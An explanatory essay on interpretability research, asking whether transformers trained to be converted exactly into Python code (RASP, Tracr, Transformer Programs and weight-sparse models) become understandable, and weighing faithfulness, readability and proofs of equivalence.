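# Does converting a neural network exactly into code make it understandable to people?

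## Background: transformers and networks built to be printed as code

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which can be words, characters, digits or other units its designers choose. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how it works by adjusting a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights determine everything the finished network does, but they are hard to interpret because they are just a long list of decimals. Interpretability researchers try to find descriptions of such networks that people can follow, usually by studying a network after it has been trained. Some instead train transformers under tight constraints that let software translate the result into an ordinary Python program with identical behaviour.

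### How a transformer computes

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running record at each position that every later component reads from and writes to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components pass results to one another by adding vectors to it.

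Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it may use, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. In symbols, the head computes softmax(QKᵀ)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions. The network then multiplies the result by another matrix of learned weights and adds it to the stream.

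A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, typically sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. Several heads and a feed-forward block make up a layer, and large networks stack many layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, has 96). After the last layer, a linear classifier multiplies the final vector by one more table to give each possible answer a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

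Reading the weights directly explains little. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, make matching changes to every table that reads from or writes to it, and get a network with different numbers and the same behaviour. Many results also have to share the same coordinates. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier feed-forward blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Softmax makes the network harder still to read, because it gives every available position at least a little weight.

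Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a network to recovering source code from a compiled program. They tried to understand networks with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and reported much less success with the feed-forward blocks of normal transformers.

### RASP and Tracr

Recovering source code from a transformer requires a programming language suited to transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program contains no weights. It transforms a sequence step by step into other sequences of the same length, using operations that mirror the parts of a transformer.

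The operation `select` corresponds to the scoring step of attention. It takes sequences of keys and queries and a predicate, which is a yes-or-no condition on a pair of values. It builds a table with one row per query and one column per key, and marks the cells where the predicate holds. With the keys [0, 1, 2], the queries [1, 2, 3] and the predicate "key is less than query", the row for query 1 has a mark only for key 0, the row for query 2 has marks for keys 0 and 1, and the row for query 3 has marks for all the keys. The operation `aggregate` then averages, row by row, the values in the marked columns. With the values [10, 20, 30], this table gives [10, 15, 20]. Element-wise operations, such as adding two sequences or comparing each entry with a number, correspond to feed-forward blocks. RASP also has an operation, `selector_width`, that counts the marks in each row. With the predicate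 "same token", it turns "hello" into [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs in the word.

A short program can reverse a sequence by pairing each position with the one at the opposite end, `flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`, and then copying the tokens across, `reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) traces this program through a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The network first computes the input's length. For "abcde", the head in layer one averages a sequence that holds 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2 at every position. The feed-forward block takes the reciprocal, 5, and subtracts the position and 1 to get [4, 3, 2, 1, 0]. The head in layer two uses these numbers as addresses and copies out "edcba".

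RASP excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, and whether one position selects another depends only on those two positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes RASP as a restricted subset of Python that permits only parallel operations. Weiss and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to imitate one of their programs, a counting task, by penalising both wrong answers and deviations from the program's attention patterns. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy. A network can therefore learn an algorithm written by a person when it is trained to follow it, but this result does not show what a network learns without such guidance.

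Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that automatically turns a RASP program into transformer weights. It graphs the program's operations, works out which values each intermediate variable can take, builds an attention head or a feed-forward block for each operation, arranges these in layers and assembles the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own slot in the residual stream, so anyone who looks at the stream can read off the state of the calculation. One of their example programs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". Its stream has 14 coordinates, 12 for the input and two for the numbers that the program computes.

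Tracr was designed to give researchers networks with known workings for testing interpretability tools. It does not help someone who starts with a trained network and wants the program.

### The constraints of a Transformer Program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the reverse direction, from transformer to program. They saw no clear way to convert an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program, so they restricted training to transformers that are simple to convert, which they called Transformer Programs.

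The residual stream of a Transformer Program holds a fixed list of named variables in separate slots, as in Tracr. Each variable takes one of k values, and its slot has k coordinates, with exactly one set to 1 and the rest to 0. On the small algorithmic tasks, the input supplies two variables, the token and the position. (For English text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, several variables together encode each word.) Each component appends its result as a new named slot instead of adding it to an existing one, so a network with L layers, H heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks ends up with (2 + L × H) × k coordinates.

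Each head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value. A switch with one setting per variable selects each of these and copies it unchanged. An ordinary head can instead mix all the coordinates of the stream into every key.

The head's predicate matches each value of the query variable to exactly one key value, though several query values may share a key value. A k × k table of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row, therefore describes the predicate completely. This constraint keeps the description short but makes some simple ideas awkward to express. For example, several human-written RASP programs sort by matching every smaller number, which this predicate cannot do. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several matches per query value and found that the networks performed about as well but were harder to understand.

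The matching key value may still occur at several positions. The head then attends to the closest one, with a penalty on the current position. If nothing matches, it attends to the first token, normally a start marker. The head copies the value from only one position so that the new variable stays within its list of permitted values, which would not include an average of "a" and "b". For counting, Friedman and colleagues added a separate type of head that sums over all matching positions and outputs a whole number with a known maximum.

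Each feed-forward block reads two variables and writes one. It computes the output with an ordinary small neural network, whose weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's. But if each variable can take k values, the block has only k² possible inputs (64 for k = 8, 256 for k = 16), so the conversion can run the network on every input and print the results as a lookup table.

These rules don't apply to the final classifier, which remains a table of real numbers that assigns each value of each variable a weight for or against every possible answer. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues call the two parts of the network a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier". A reader who has followed every rule in the extracted program must still make sense of a sum of decimals.

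Standard training adjusts weights in small steps, which is impossible for a switch that is either on or off. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a continuous version of the network and gradually make it discrete. Each switch and each row of a predicate starts as a probability distribution over its options. At every training step, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax draws a random blend of the options from that distribution. A temperature setting controls how mixed the blends are. On the algorithmic tasks, it falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, by which time nearly every blend consists of a single option. The researchers then keep only the most probable option for each choice, and the Python program reproduces the resulting discrete network.

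The search often misses good solutions. On the reversing task with sequences of up to 16 tokens, networks trained from random settings got about 24% of tokens right, although a perfect program exists within the constraints. When the researchers set the attention heads and the inputs of the feed-forward block by hand and left the rest to training, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the other reached 80.8%. With sequences of up to eight tokens (16 for the two bracket-matching tasks), the best Transformer Programs scored above 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and in the hardest setting the accuracy gap exceeded 50%. A network built to be converted into code may therefore be less accurate than the one a person would otherwise have used.

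### A worked example: a1b2b2a gives 1

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy task. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter. The answer is the digit that followed that letter earlier in the input, or a special "unknown" token if the letter has not occurred before. For the input a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The network has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks. With k = 10, its residual stream grows from 20 coordinates at the input to 40 at the end.

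The first head reads the position as both query and key, and the token as value. Its predicate pairs position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on, so that the head copies the previous token into a new variable:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

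The second head uses the token as its query, the first head's output as its key, and the token again as its value. For letters, its predicate is equality, so the query "a" matches the key "a". At position 7 the token is "a". The only earlier position where the first head's output is "a" is position 2, where the token is 1. The second head copies that 1 to position 7, and the classifier converts it into the answer.

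The same two rules cover the other cases. The letter b first appears at position 3, so no earlier position has "b" in the new variable, and the second head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". If another b replaced the final a after the second 2, positions 4 and 6 would both match, and the head would choose 6 because it is closer. The choice would make no difference, since both positions hold a 2.

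Elhage and colleagues had already found this two-step mechanism in ordinary small transformers and named it the induction head. Among those transformers, it develops only in networks with at least two attention layers. The example's code is easier for specialists to understand because they already know the algorithm.

The printed code differs slightly from the account above. For position 9, the last one the network can handle, the first head's predicate points to position 0 instead of position 8. The second head never needs that entry, because there is no later position to search for it, and the program makes no mistakes on the held-out test set. But no comment in the code explains this, so readers have to work it out themselves.

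This example takes a minute to work out. Programs for harder tasks run to hundreds of lines or more, with many heads that feed into one another and no familiar algorithm to recognise. Friedman and colleagues describe their programs as easy to interpret, but concede in the same paper that they "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". This leaves open whether a person who has the exact code understands the network.

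## What "interpretable by construction" claims and what understanding would require

A model is "interpretable by construction" if people can understand it because of how it was designed, without a separate analysis afterwards. Friedman and colleagues claim this for their extracted programs, which they call "considerably easier to interpret" than the networks behind them, partly because a programmer can pause the code at any line with an ordinary Python debugger and inspect the variables. In their more cautious closing discussion, they ask whether programs are easier to understand, especially large ones for complex tasks. They answer that a reader can at least trace how information moves between positions and components. For harder tasks, they suggest reading the program as a "collection of individually interpretable feature functions" instead of a single algorithm.

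The idea predates Transformer Programs. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in themselves, instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. Friedman and colleagues cite her paper as sharing their motivation. Textbook examples of interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, fit on a page. A transformer printed as a thousand lines of Python resembles a rule list but is much longer, so it isn't obvious that it has the same benefits.

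### Faithful, readable, understood

"Interpretable by construction" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the code is faithful, meaning it gives the same output as the discretised network on every input. The second is that each part is readable, so a person can say what a given predicate, lookup table or variable does. The third is that someone understands the whole and can explain how the parts together produce the answer.

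A description can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A printout of all the weights of an ordinary transformer, together with the arithmetic that uses them, is faithful, but nobody can read it. The sentence "this program sorts its input" is easy to read and understand, but it is unfaithful if the program sometimes sorts wrongly. Faithfulness depends only on the code and the network, whereas readability and understanding also depend on the reader.

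In their remark about feature functions, Friedman and colleagues give up the claim that the whole program is interpretable, at least for harder tasks, but still claim that its parts are. The parts vary in how easy they are to interpret. In their program for finding names in news text, one value of a learned word variable groups Australia, France, Spain and England, while another groups "second", "told", "b", "did" and "spokesman".

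### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make Transformer Programs more accurate and shorter. They kept the separate named slots in the residual stream and changed three other things. During training, they gradually move from Gumbel-Softmax to a related function that favours sharper choices. They give the counting heads information about position, so that these heads can output fractions. And they let the matching heads blend the yes-or-no predicate with a continuous score:

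attention = g × (predicate match) + (1 − g) × (score)

A small neural network sets g, a number between 0 and 1, based on how much the predicate's attention pattern differs from a reference pattern.

The blend weakens the guarantee of faithfulness. A printed predicate describes such a head completely only if g equals 1. Otherwise the code must also include the score function and the network that sets g. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction procedure as largely unchanged, and treat the blend mainly as an influence on which predicates the network learns. The code excerpts they print contain predicates and attention calls but no blend, so a reader can't tell from them whether the code reproduces the network exactly. A smaller problem is that the fractions can make later lookup tables longer. A count over eight positions has only nine possible results, while a sum of any selection from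 eight different fractions can have up to 256.

Lai-Dang and colleagues measured accuracy and program length. Each "line" they counted is an active component, meaning a branch or return statement in a predicate, a call that selects or aggregates, or a step that reads the classifier weights. Programs for eight text and algorithmic benchmarks, among others, shrank by widely varying amounts. The program that sorts questions by type went from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. The program that sorts news by topic went only from 1,881 lines to 1,790.

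The gains in accuracy are harder to judge. On the "double histogram" task, which asks how many distinct tokens occur equally often, Lai-Dang and colleagues report 91.81% for their method and 66.78% for ordinary Transformer Programs. That baseline is weak, since Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for their best program on the same task, also with sequences of up to eight tokens.

As evidence of readability, Lai-Dang and colleagues compare two pairs of predicates from their double-histogram programs. In one pair, the older program uses seven branches to match each position with another. The new program uses four: positions 0, 3 and 4 look at position 7; positions 1, 2 and 5 look at position 6; position 6 looks at position 1; and position 7 looks at position 0. The new predicate is quicker to read, but it is a different function, not a clearer version of the older one, and a reader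 still can't tell why position 3 should look at position 7 to count tokens. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that the complexity of their programs "can impede human understanding" and call for tools to simplify or summarise them. In both papers on program extraction, the only people who read the code were the researchers themselves.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a different constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This guarantees that each neuron connects to few other components, but not that it corresponds to anything people would recognise. The method doesn't convert the network into code. The remaining weights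 are still decimals, and attention still uses softmax.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, and froze every deleted component at its average value. They called what remained a circuit and measured its size by counting its connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary transformers that predict Python code equally well.

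Gao and colleagues then interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, spending about one researcher-day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. An early feed-forward block detects whether a token opens a string and with which kind of mark, and a later attention head finds that token and copies the kind of mark to the end. The circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. They also reasoned that a stray open bracket in a comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both attacks worked, and dilution also worked on the full network and on ordinary transformers of similar ability.

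This is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers predicted mistakes that nobody would expect from the task alone. But it comes from a few circuits they chose, and they doubted that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without examples from the task. They also acknowledge that small circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model "a downside of our approach", accepted to get clean circuits. The paper estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability.

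Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, has since checked parts of this work by training his own small sparse models on simple stories. He, too, usually found smaller circuits that looked interpretable. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it must continue a sentence with "is" if the sentence contains a male name and "when" if it contains a female name. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

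In another test, a model had to refer back to the first of two people in a sentence as "him" or "her". Drori pruned it using only sentences that named one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, so they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been using that rule. Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. He also set deleted components to zero instead of to their average, and suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Still, his experiments show that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent how the original model works.

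*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights rather than circuits, including weights from the OpenAI model. For each weight, a language model wrote short Python rules describing the text on which that weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". The researchers then left the weight on only where the rule applied and checked, on new text, whether this restored most of the network's performance. A rule could apply to at most half of all tokens. Under their strictest criterion, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

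That is a large difference, but it still leaves most non-zero weights unexplained. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. No human readers took part. A language model wrote the rules, and replacing it with another changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

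In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean, and argued that anyone making this claim should give a specific definition. He distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strictest sense, it means that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". More practically, it means that a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Decomposability concerns the parts, and requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses this last term differently, to mean that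 a person understands the procedure by which the finished model produces its output. Transformer Programs do badly on algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, since Friedman and colleagues can't guarantee that training will find a good program even where one exists. But this has little bearing on whether people can understand the program that training did find.

Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable merely because of its form. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* likewise notes that a person can't work out a model's decision by thought alone when the model has a very large number of rules, even simple ones. Python code made up of a very large number of simple statements has the same problem.

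Lipton also pointed out that a large model may need little work for a single input. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each input follows only one path through them. Extracted programs save less work in this way, because every component runs at every position. The best Transformer Program for reversing eight tokens has three layers, each with eight heads and two feed-forward blocks, for a total of 30 components. Simulating it by hand would mean working out 240 intermediate values before adding up the classifier weights.

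Extracted code suggests that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, at least if simulation means working through the steps. Anyone can follow the rule that positions 0, 3 and 4 look at position 7, but following it doesn't supply an intuitive explanation for it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, instead ranks these properties and holds that any simulatable model is also decomposable.

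### Four tests of understanding

Lipton's definitions lead to four tests for a reader of an extracted program. Simulatability suggests asking the reader to predict the program's outputs. Decomposability suggests asking what would happen if someone edited a given part, and which part is to blame for an error. Strict simulatability means holding the entire model in mind, which requires a short description, so the reader should also be able to state the algorithm briefly.

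Such tests have some precedent. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by showing people mathematical formulas and recording how often they chose the correct output from several options. It measured decomposability by asking them how a formula would behave as one of its variables changed.

The small program that returns 1 for a1b2b2a shows what each test involves. Its first head copies the previous token, and its second head finds the position where the copied token equals the final letter.

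| Test | Question for the reader | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | What does the program return for c3d2c? | 3 |
| Predicting the effect of an edit | In the first head's predicate, someone pairs position 2 with position 0 instead of position 1. What changes? | a1b2b2a now gives "unknown". Answers change only if the final letter's sole earlier occurrence is at position 1. |
| Locating a fault | The program wrongly gives "unknown" for a1b2b2a but correctly gives 1 for b2a1a. Where is the mistake? | In the first head's entry for position 2, since the second head evidently still matches the letter a |
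| Stating the algorithm briefly | How does the program work? | It finds the latest earlier occurrence of the final letter and copies the token that follows it. |

Predicting a program's outputs is the easiest test to pass without understanding the program. The best Transformer Program for sorting scored 99.83%, so someone who knows it is meant to sort can predict nearly all its outputs without reading the code. A useful version of the test must include inputs on which the program goes wrong, such as the long lists Gao and colleagues used. Someone can also pass by executing the code line by line, without learning anything general from it.

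It is harder to predict the effect of an edit without understanding the program, because knowledge of the task doesn't help. The reader must know what the edited part does and which later parts read its output. Tracing a wrong answer back to its cause requires the same knowledge. A debugger makes this easier, which supports Friedman and colleagues' case. But a person can sometimes find a faulty line by trial and error without knowing what the rest of the program does.

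A short summary of the algorithm has to describe how the program works, not just its task. Friedman and colleagues' best program for listing tokens in order of frequency scored 75.69%. "It orders tokens by frequency" describes what they wanted the program to do, but it doesn't explain how the program reaches its answers or why so many of them are wrong. One way to check a summary is to ask someone who hasn't seen the code to use the summary to predict the program's outputs, including its errors.

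### Two arguments that complete access is not enough

One argument that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it comes from neuroscience. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a microprocessor. They had a complete map of its transistors, but the methods did not lead to a satisfactory account of how the chip processes information.

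The study is weaker as an argument against extracted programs. Engineers do understand microprocessors, because they have the design, in which named units have documented purposes and combine into larger ones. The study's methods failed to recover that design, though better methods might have recovered it from the same data. But an extracted program has no design to recover, because it came out of training and nobody decided what a given head was for, so a reader may look for a purpose that isn't there.

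Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that researchers can define a network that recognises objects in under 100 lines of code, and that they understand those lines. After training, researchers also have a complete description of the network, including every weight and elementary operation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels that they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that understanding has so far required a compact description.

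They illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a compact way to judge a Go position, despite centuries of instructional books, and a small set of rules always leaves out a lot that matters. They expect networks with broad abilities to resemble Go because the world is full of detail that no one can summarise. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but they couldn't work out these facts from a general principle.

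This explanation fits some extracted programs better than others. A program that finds names in news text has to store facts about thousands of words, such as which of them are countries, and rewriting the program can't remove that requirement. But reversing or sorting a short list doesn't require storing so many facts. Weiss and colleagues' hand-written RASP programs for both tasks need two layers with one head each, whereas the best Transformer Programs have three layers with eight heads each. Even the toy program for a1b2b2a, whose algorithm fits in one sentence, came to 107 lines when Lai-Dang and colleagues trained their own version. For such tasks, the length of the code comes from training and from the format, so it may be possible to remove much of the code. Each trained program would have to be checked individually to find out whether it has a short, accurate description.

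Lillicrap and Kording recommend describing networks by their architecture, training objective and learning rule, which are all compact. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same approach, but adds that shorter descriptions of the trained networks themselves may exist and would give a further sense of understanding. For extracted programs, the training recipe alone isn't enough, because Friedman and colleagues got both near-perfect and much weaker reversing programs from the same recipe. Someone who knew only the recipe couldn't tell which of these programs they had, let alone predict the effect of an edit.

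Compactness may also be too strict a requirement. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people might find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description. Someone who knows one part of a program well can pass two of the four tests, predicting the effect of an edit and locating a fault, without having a summary of the rest.

### The case for exact code

Defenders of exact conversion can reply that it solves a problem these arguments don't address. Most explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning they are made separately after training, and they may not match the network. Lipton's examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision and can change completely when the image shifts by one pixel. He also describes a game-playing system with a second model that learned to give the kind of explanations human players give. These explanations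 can sound plausible even if they don't describe how the system chose its moves. Drori's circuits may also fail to match the network, even though they consist of pieces of it.

An exact conversion leaves no doubt that the code matches the discretised network. The network follows every rule in the code, including any that look strange to a reader, and it doesn't use variables that the rules leave out. Adaptive Transformer Programs would offer the same assurance only if their code included their blended scores, and weight-sparse transformers don't offer it for their pruned circuits.

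The guarantee of exactness covers the code but not a reader's summary of it. "This head copies the previous token" is a post hoc explanation, and for the toy program it is slightly wrong, because the entry for position 9 points elsewhere. With exact code, anyone can compare such a statement with the lines it describes and find the exception. With an ordinary transformer, a similar statement about a head usually rests on a sample of inputs, so exceptions can go unnoticed.

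The other part of the reply is that nobody understands large software all at once either. Programmers routinely fix bugs in systems after reading only a small fraction of the code, and it would be odd to say they understand nothing. On this view, a thousand lines of extracted Python are no harder to understand than a thousand lines of any other code, and Friedman and colleagues' collection of feature functions is intelligible in the way programs normally are.

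The comparison with ordinary software holds only in part. People can understand software in pieces because programmers choose names that describe a purpose, limit what each module can access, and write comments and tests. In an extracted program, a variable has a name like `attn_0_3_outputs`, which shows where it came from but not what it means, and any later component may read it. The classifier then adds up weights from all the variables. A reader may correctly work out that one head raises the score for the answer "1" whenever a 1 occurs early in the input, and still predict the wrong output because two other heads lower the same score by more. To know what a part contributes to the answer, the reader has to trace every later use of its output and compare its effect with everything else in the sum.

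## Proofs of equivalence: what exact conversion guarantees

Extracted code is guaranteed to match the discretised network on every input it can accept. This guarantee follows from the conversion method, which works one component at a time, not from tests with sample inputs.

### How a network becomes a Python program

Once training has ended and every switch and every row of every predicate has a single setting, Friedman and colleagues turn each attention head into a Python function that takes a query value and a key value and returns true or false. Query values with the same key value share a branch of the function. In one of their bracket-matching programs, a head maps 15 of its 16 query values to the same key value, so its function needs only two branches. Another head in that program copies the previous token and needs 15 branches, because almost every position attends to a different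 position.

The next lines of code apply the function to the sequence. In `select_closest(tokens, positions, predicate_0_0)`, the tokens are the keys and the positions are the queries, as determined by two of the head's switches that were set during training. `select_closest` picks the position to attend to, and `aggregate` copies the value found there into a new variable. Both are library functions that are the same in every program.

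The lookup tables for feed-forward blocks can cover counts as well as tokens and positions, because every count has a known maximum. A head that counts matches among eight tokens can return at most 8, and a later head that adds up such counts can return at most 64. A block that reads two of these sums, each from 0 to 64, needs a table of 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs, compared with 64 pairs for a block that reads two eight-valued variables. To shorten the table, the converter leaves out every entry that produces the most common output and makes that output the default.

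The double-histogram task is to count the distinct tokens that occur equally often. In one program for this task, a head matches every digit with itself, so its sum is the number of times the current token occurs. A feed-forward block takes this count and returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. These outputs are arbitrary labels, and a reader can learn their purpose only from how later parts of the program use them. In the classifier, the label 0 raises the scores of the answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of larger answers. Friedman and colleagues explain that if one token takes up several of the eight places, few others can occur just as often.

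The conversion stores the classifier's table of real numbers, unchanged, in a separate file. Each value of a variable has its own row of weights, except that a count has a single row, which the program multiplies by the count. The total scores for different answers can be very close. In one program examined in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), the winning answer scored 13.771 and the runner-up 13.766, so rounding the totals to two decimal places would produce a tie.

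Friedman and colleagues also make the code easier to read without changing what it does. They delete branches the program can never reach and replace internal numbers with the tokens they stand for. If a head copies tokens, its output also appears as tokens. The outputs of feed-forward blocks remain numbers because they don't correspond to anything in the input.

### Equal outputs and matching parts

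The argument for equivalence is by induction. The program and the network start from the same tokens and positions. If all the variables computed so far have the same values in both, the next variable does too, because the function that computes it covers every input the corresponding component could receive. The program and the network therefore agree at every step, and the classifier adds up the same numbers in both. The argument depends on each component having a finite list of possible inputs. Friedman and colleagues considered letting the network learn real-valued input variables, but warned that it might then be impossible to list every input of a feed-forward block.

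This establishes more than equal outputs, because each function in the code corresponds to one component of the network and each intermediate variable has the same value in both. A program could match a network's outputs without having this property. For example, a network that takes one to seven tokens drawn from six symbols has 335,922 possible inputs. A table listing the network's answer to each would be an exact conversion, but no row would correspond to an attention head, and the table wouldn't show how the network reached its answers.

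Networks can also reach the same answers using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this in RASP. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 transformers from each algorithm, with different weights and architectures. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would do little to distinguish them. Sun and Toneva then compared the internal vectors of each group of networks, where a score near 1 means the comparison can't tell two groups apart. Scores among the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while scores between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01.

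The reader can tell such networks apart from their extracted code, because if the code counts duplicates, so does the network. Experiments on the code are also experiments on the network. Changing one branch of a predicate is the same edit as moving the single 1 in one row of the head's table, and produces the same new outputs. A test that asks people to predict an edit's effect therefore has a definite right answer.

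The code is guaranteed to match the network only in each component's inputs and outputs. The lookup table for a feed-forward block, for example, gives the block's output for every input, but doesn't describe what the neurons inside do. This loses little, because later components use only the output.

### The gap between the soft network and the program

The guarantee applies only to the network after discretisation. During training, a head may read a blend of several variables, and later components may come to depend on that blend. If a head gives 51% of its weight to the token variable and 49% to the position variable, discretisation keeps the token and discards the position, although the network was using both. The extracted program exactly reproduces the network with this damage.

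Lee and colleagues measured this loss on a task in which the network reads two numbers of one or two digits and writes out their sum. After 71 of 500 passes through the training data, the soft network had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. The program extracted from the same saved weights got every answer digit right on 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

Lee and colleagues scored the soft network on both the digits and the filler symbols that pad unused answer positions, but they scored the program only on the digits. This difference can't explain the drop, because the program had fewer symbols to get right.

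A better explanation is that the researchers extracted the program early in training. On their standard schedule, the temperature would still have been about 1.3 at that stage, far above its final 0.01, so the network was still relying on mixed choices. By the end of the run, after training had pushed the network toward discrete choices, sequence accuracy was 56.12%. The network had largely adapted to discrete choices, but it never recovered the accuracy it had reached with mixed ones.

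The size of the loss also varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues trained five networks on the double-histogram task from different random starting points. All five soft networks reached sequence accuracies above 99.89%, but the final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. A soft network's high score is thus poor evidence that its program will be accurate. Friedman and colleagues report accuracy after discretisation for their task of finding names in text, so their figure describes the model that readers of the code would study.

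The guarantee is also limited to inputs within the length and vocabulary the network was built for, because the predicates have no branches for anything else. It applies to the conversion procedure, but the software that carries out the procedure could still contain a bug. Lee and colleagues evaluated the soft network, the discretised network and the Python program separately rather than assume that all three would agree.

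Equivalence also doesn't show that the network is right. One of Lee and colleagues' final addition programs returns 31 for 19 + 22. The exact conversion lets people study this mistake, but they can find it only by running the program on that input or working through the code. Proving that a program adds correctly would require comparing it with a definition of addition, which the conversion doesn't use.

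### Exact conversions of opaque networks

An exact conversion is not enough to make a network understandable, because exact conversions exist even for networks that everyone regards as opaque.

The simplest exact conversion is to type out the network's arithmetic. For comparison, Friedman and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on their algorithmic tasks, with 256 coordinates in the residual stream. With weight matrices of the usual size, the attention heads in one layer of such a network have 4 × 256 × 256 = 262,144 weights. A short script could print all the network's weights as Python, with one function for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block.

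Apart from rounding, this program would give the same outputs as the network, without any loss from discretisation. Its functions would correspond one to one to the network's components, and a programmer could pause it in a debugger and inspect every variable. Even so, a reader would learn no more from it than from the original tables of weights.

Networks can also be converted into decision trees. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) derived equivalent trees for feed-forward and convolutional networks and presented them as "providing interpretability". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feed-forward network whose neurons set negative results to zero has a tree with exactly the same output for every input.

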